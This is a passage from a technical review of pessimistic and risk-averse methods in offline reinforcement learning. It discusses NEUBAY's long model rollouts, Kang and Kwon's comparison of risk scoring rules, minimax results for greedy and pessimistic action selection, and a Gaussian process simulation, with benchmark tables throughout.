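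- It stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the records. There is no other limit except the length of the episode.
- It rescales the model's internal features at every step, a technique called layer normalization. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps.
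- It uses 100 ensemble members instead of the usual handful, and keeps the same member throughout a rollout.

In one test on a running robot, predictions without layer normalization diverged after about ten steps. With it, they stayed bounded.

NEUBAY's stopping rule uses the same disagreement as a conventional penalty, but uses it to decide when to stop relying on the model and switch to the value estimate. This is still a form of caution, although it does not deliberately lower the score of an uncertain step as a penalty does.

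Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. In the locomotion tasks, simulated robots run, hop or walk. In Adroit, a robot hand manipulates objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The table gives average normalized scores.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
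| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was behind on all four averages, though only slightly on the first, where MOPO scored 70.3. It had the best mean score on seven individual datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on three of them. Some results varied widely between training runs. For example, NEUBAY scored 106.4 on one walking dataset, against a previous best of 95.5, but the standard deviation over six runs was 23.

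NEUBAY's results depended more on the kind of data than on the kind of robot. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as those from random actions, and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage. On datasets of similar quality but narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Narrow data give the ensemble little basis for predicting situations the data don't cover, so an average over its members may be a poor guide to the real world.

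Long rollouts were essential. Ni and colleagues shortened them by lowering the stopping threshold from the highest disagreement on recorded steps to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles. The average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, respectively. At the lowest threshold, scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, and the estimated values far exceeded the policies' actual returns. Shorter rollouts accumulate less model error, so these failures support the explanation of Sims and colleagues.

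Ni and colleagues also added a penalty on disagreement to NEUBAY. The Adroit and AntMaze averages below leave out the tasks on which it scored zero.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

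The effect of a penalty varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one hopping dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on a dataset of random hopping it doubled the score to 48.2. Heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The comparison is also biased toward having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues kept the learning rate and the mix of real and simulated data that had worked best without one.

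They had chosen those two settings separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real environment. The competing methods are tuned the same way, but someone with only a fixed dataset cannot do this. A method that needs careful tuning, including of its penalty weights, is therefore harder to use offline than its benchmark scores suggest.

The policy's memory contributed less than the slot-machine example might suggest. Without it, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory was indispensable only in AntMaze. Most of NEUBAY's success on the locomotion tasks therefore seems to come from longer rollouts and better models, which a planner could use while keeping its penalty. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters.

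### Ten ways to score the same returns

A cautious method still needs a risk measure. In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) compared ten scoring rules while keeping the rest of their method the same. The method has no model of the environment. It learns a distribution of returns for each state and action from the records, generates several actions similar to the recorded ones, and chooses the one with the highest score.

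The comparison used two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, one with teleporters that have random destinations and one with noisy data from an exploring robot. The table gives success rates and standard deviations over five training runs for seven of the rules.

| Scoring rule | Teleport maze | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 38 ± 7% | 84 ± 2% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 46 ± 8% | 85 ± 4% |
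| Entropic risk | 44 ± 16% | 86 ± 4% |
| CVaR | 54 ± 16% | 2 ± 1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 25 ± 11% | 64 ± 27% |
| Sortino ratio | 30 ± 8% | 70 ± 8% |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71 ± 7% | 93 ± 3% |

The Sortino ratio, which divides the average return (usually measured from a target) by the downside deviation, did worse than the plain mean in both mazes. This result may not carry over to FinPILOT's penalty, because a ratio behaves differently when returns are negative. In a related maze from the same collection, the possible returns run from −200 to 0. With negative returns, a larger spread improves the ratio. For example, an average of −100 gives a ratio of −10 when the spread is 10, but −2 when the spread is 50. If Kang and Kwon calculated the ratios directly from returns on this scale, both ratios rewarded the risk they were supposed to discourage. FinPILOT's penalty avoids this problem because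 it subtracts λ times the downside deviation, so a larger deviation always lowers the score.

CVaR's collapse is evidence against strong CVaR penalties on noisy data, but weak ones remain untested. Kang and Kwon tried several settings for CVaR and reported the best. These cannot have included very mild settings, because CVaR over nearly all outcomes is almost the same as the mean, and using the mean succeeded 84% of the time.

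Kang and Kwon's own rule gives less weight to an outcome the higher it ranks in the distribution. If F(p) is the return that a fraction p of outcomes fall below, the rule closely approximates

$$(\delta+1)\int_0^1 F(p)\,(1-p)^{\delta}\,dp ,$$

where δ sets the degree of caution. This is the average of the lowest of δ + 1 independent draws. With the default δ = 2, each action therefore gets the expected worst result of three attempts. For normally distributed returns, that equals the mean minus 0.85 standard deviations. Expressed as a penalty on downside deviation, the weight is about 1.2, eight times the largest that FinPILOT tests.

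Translating δ into standard deviations in this way shows where caution becomes excessive. The table covers three mazes, with one goal in each.

| δ | Equivalent deduction, in standard deviations | Noisy data | Giant maze | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82% | 44% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 90% | 54% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 94% | 58% | 87% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 91% | 30% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.16 | 65% | 30% | 82% |
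| 5 | 1.27 | 0% | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0% | 30% | 85% |

On the noisy data, a small increase in the deduction makes the difference between good performance and total failure. In the humanoid maze, the level of caution hardly matters. The default value works well in all three, but Kang and Kwon needed δ = 7 for the teleport maze. The scores of 71% and 93% also match their results for the first of five goals in each maze, while over all five the method averaged 57% and 84%.

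Kang and Kwon attribute the higher success rates to lower variance in the learned returns. Their rule produced the lowest variance in the three mazes where they measured it. But CVaR raised the variance by 8% in the teleport maze and still improved the success rate from 38% to 54%, so lower variance cannot be the whole explanation.

For a planner, the most useful part of this experiment is the warning about strong penalties. The returns vary because of random events and the mix of good and bad behavior in the data, whereas a planner's particles vary because of noise its designer chose. The experiment contains no forecast error of that kind. The ranking of the rules also may not apply to a planner, especially for FinPILOT, whose nearly symmetric returns leave little difference between several of the rules.

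### Which data favor pessimism

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues studied the simplest offline problem, in which a learner sees a fixed number of rewards from each of several actions and must then commit to one. A greedy learner chooses the action with the highest average reward. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average, while an optimistic learner adds it. They proved that all three rules are minimax optimal, meaning that each rule's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the lowest worst-case loss any rule can achieve.

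A two-action example shows how that is possible. The records contain 100 rewards from one action and 4 from the other, all with a standard deviation of 1. The margin is one standard error, which is 0.1 for the frequent action and 0.5 for the rare one. The middle columns give the chance of choosing the worse action when the true difference is 0.5. The last column gives the largest average loss over all true differences.

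| Rule | Frequent action is better | Rare action is better | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16% | 16% | 0.09 |
| Pessimistic | 4% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Optimistic | 42% | 4% | 0.21 |

Four times as much data on both actions would halve all three losses, so the rules improve at the same rate, but they fail on different kinds of data. Pessimism suits records from a competent operator, who will have used the good actions often. Optimism suits records in which the best action is rare, and the greedy rule is a compromise between them. NEUBAY's results fit this pattern, since heavy penalties usually hurt performance on low-quality data and made little difference on data that included expert behavior.

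Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can be best in every environment, because a rule that does as well as possible in one will do arbitrarily worse than some other rule in another. To justify pessimism, they needed a different criterion, which tolerates larger losses where the value of the best action is hard to estimate. A pessimistic rule may therefore leave a good but rarely tried action unused.

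The amount of data matters as well as its source. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) shows both effects in a simulation. The learner chooses among four actions, and its records contain 30 to 170 steps. The fourth action is worse than the others on average and appears in only 3% of the records. The learner subtracts 0.75 standard deviations of its uncertainty from each action's estimated value. Guo's full method can also borrow data from related tasks, but the penalty's effect is easiest to follow without that data.

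With 30 steps, there is a 40% chance that the records contain no example of the fourth action. Its estimated value is then close to the default of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The best action has an average true value of −0.22, so a greedy learner that estimates this value accurately would prefer the unseen action. The penalty lowers the unseen action's score to about −0.375, so the learner correctly chooses the best action. With 170 steps, the chance of no example is only 0.6%. A few examples pull the estimate towards the true average of −0.45, which makes a greedy learner more likely to reject the action too. The penalty should therefore matter less as the records grow. The simulation also favours pessimism because the rare action is the bad one. If it were the best, the same penalty would delay its discovery.

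Guo's analysis also shows when a penalty causes little loss. In each state, if the penalty on the chosen action is large enough to cover any overestimate of its value, the loss from choosing it over the best action is at most the best action's penalty plus any underestimate of the best action's value. Uncertainty about bad actions then does no harm, however many there are, so the data only need to cover the good ones, as in MOPO's guarantee.

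Guo's method learns values without simulating futures, so its penalty corresponds to the one that Evers and colleagues place on disagreement about a plan's average return. Both penalties should shrink as data accumulate. Ten more years of prices would barely reduce FinPILOT's penalty, even if the forecast's average errors became much smaller, because the penalty depends on the spread across its particles, and most of that spread comes from daily market movements.
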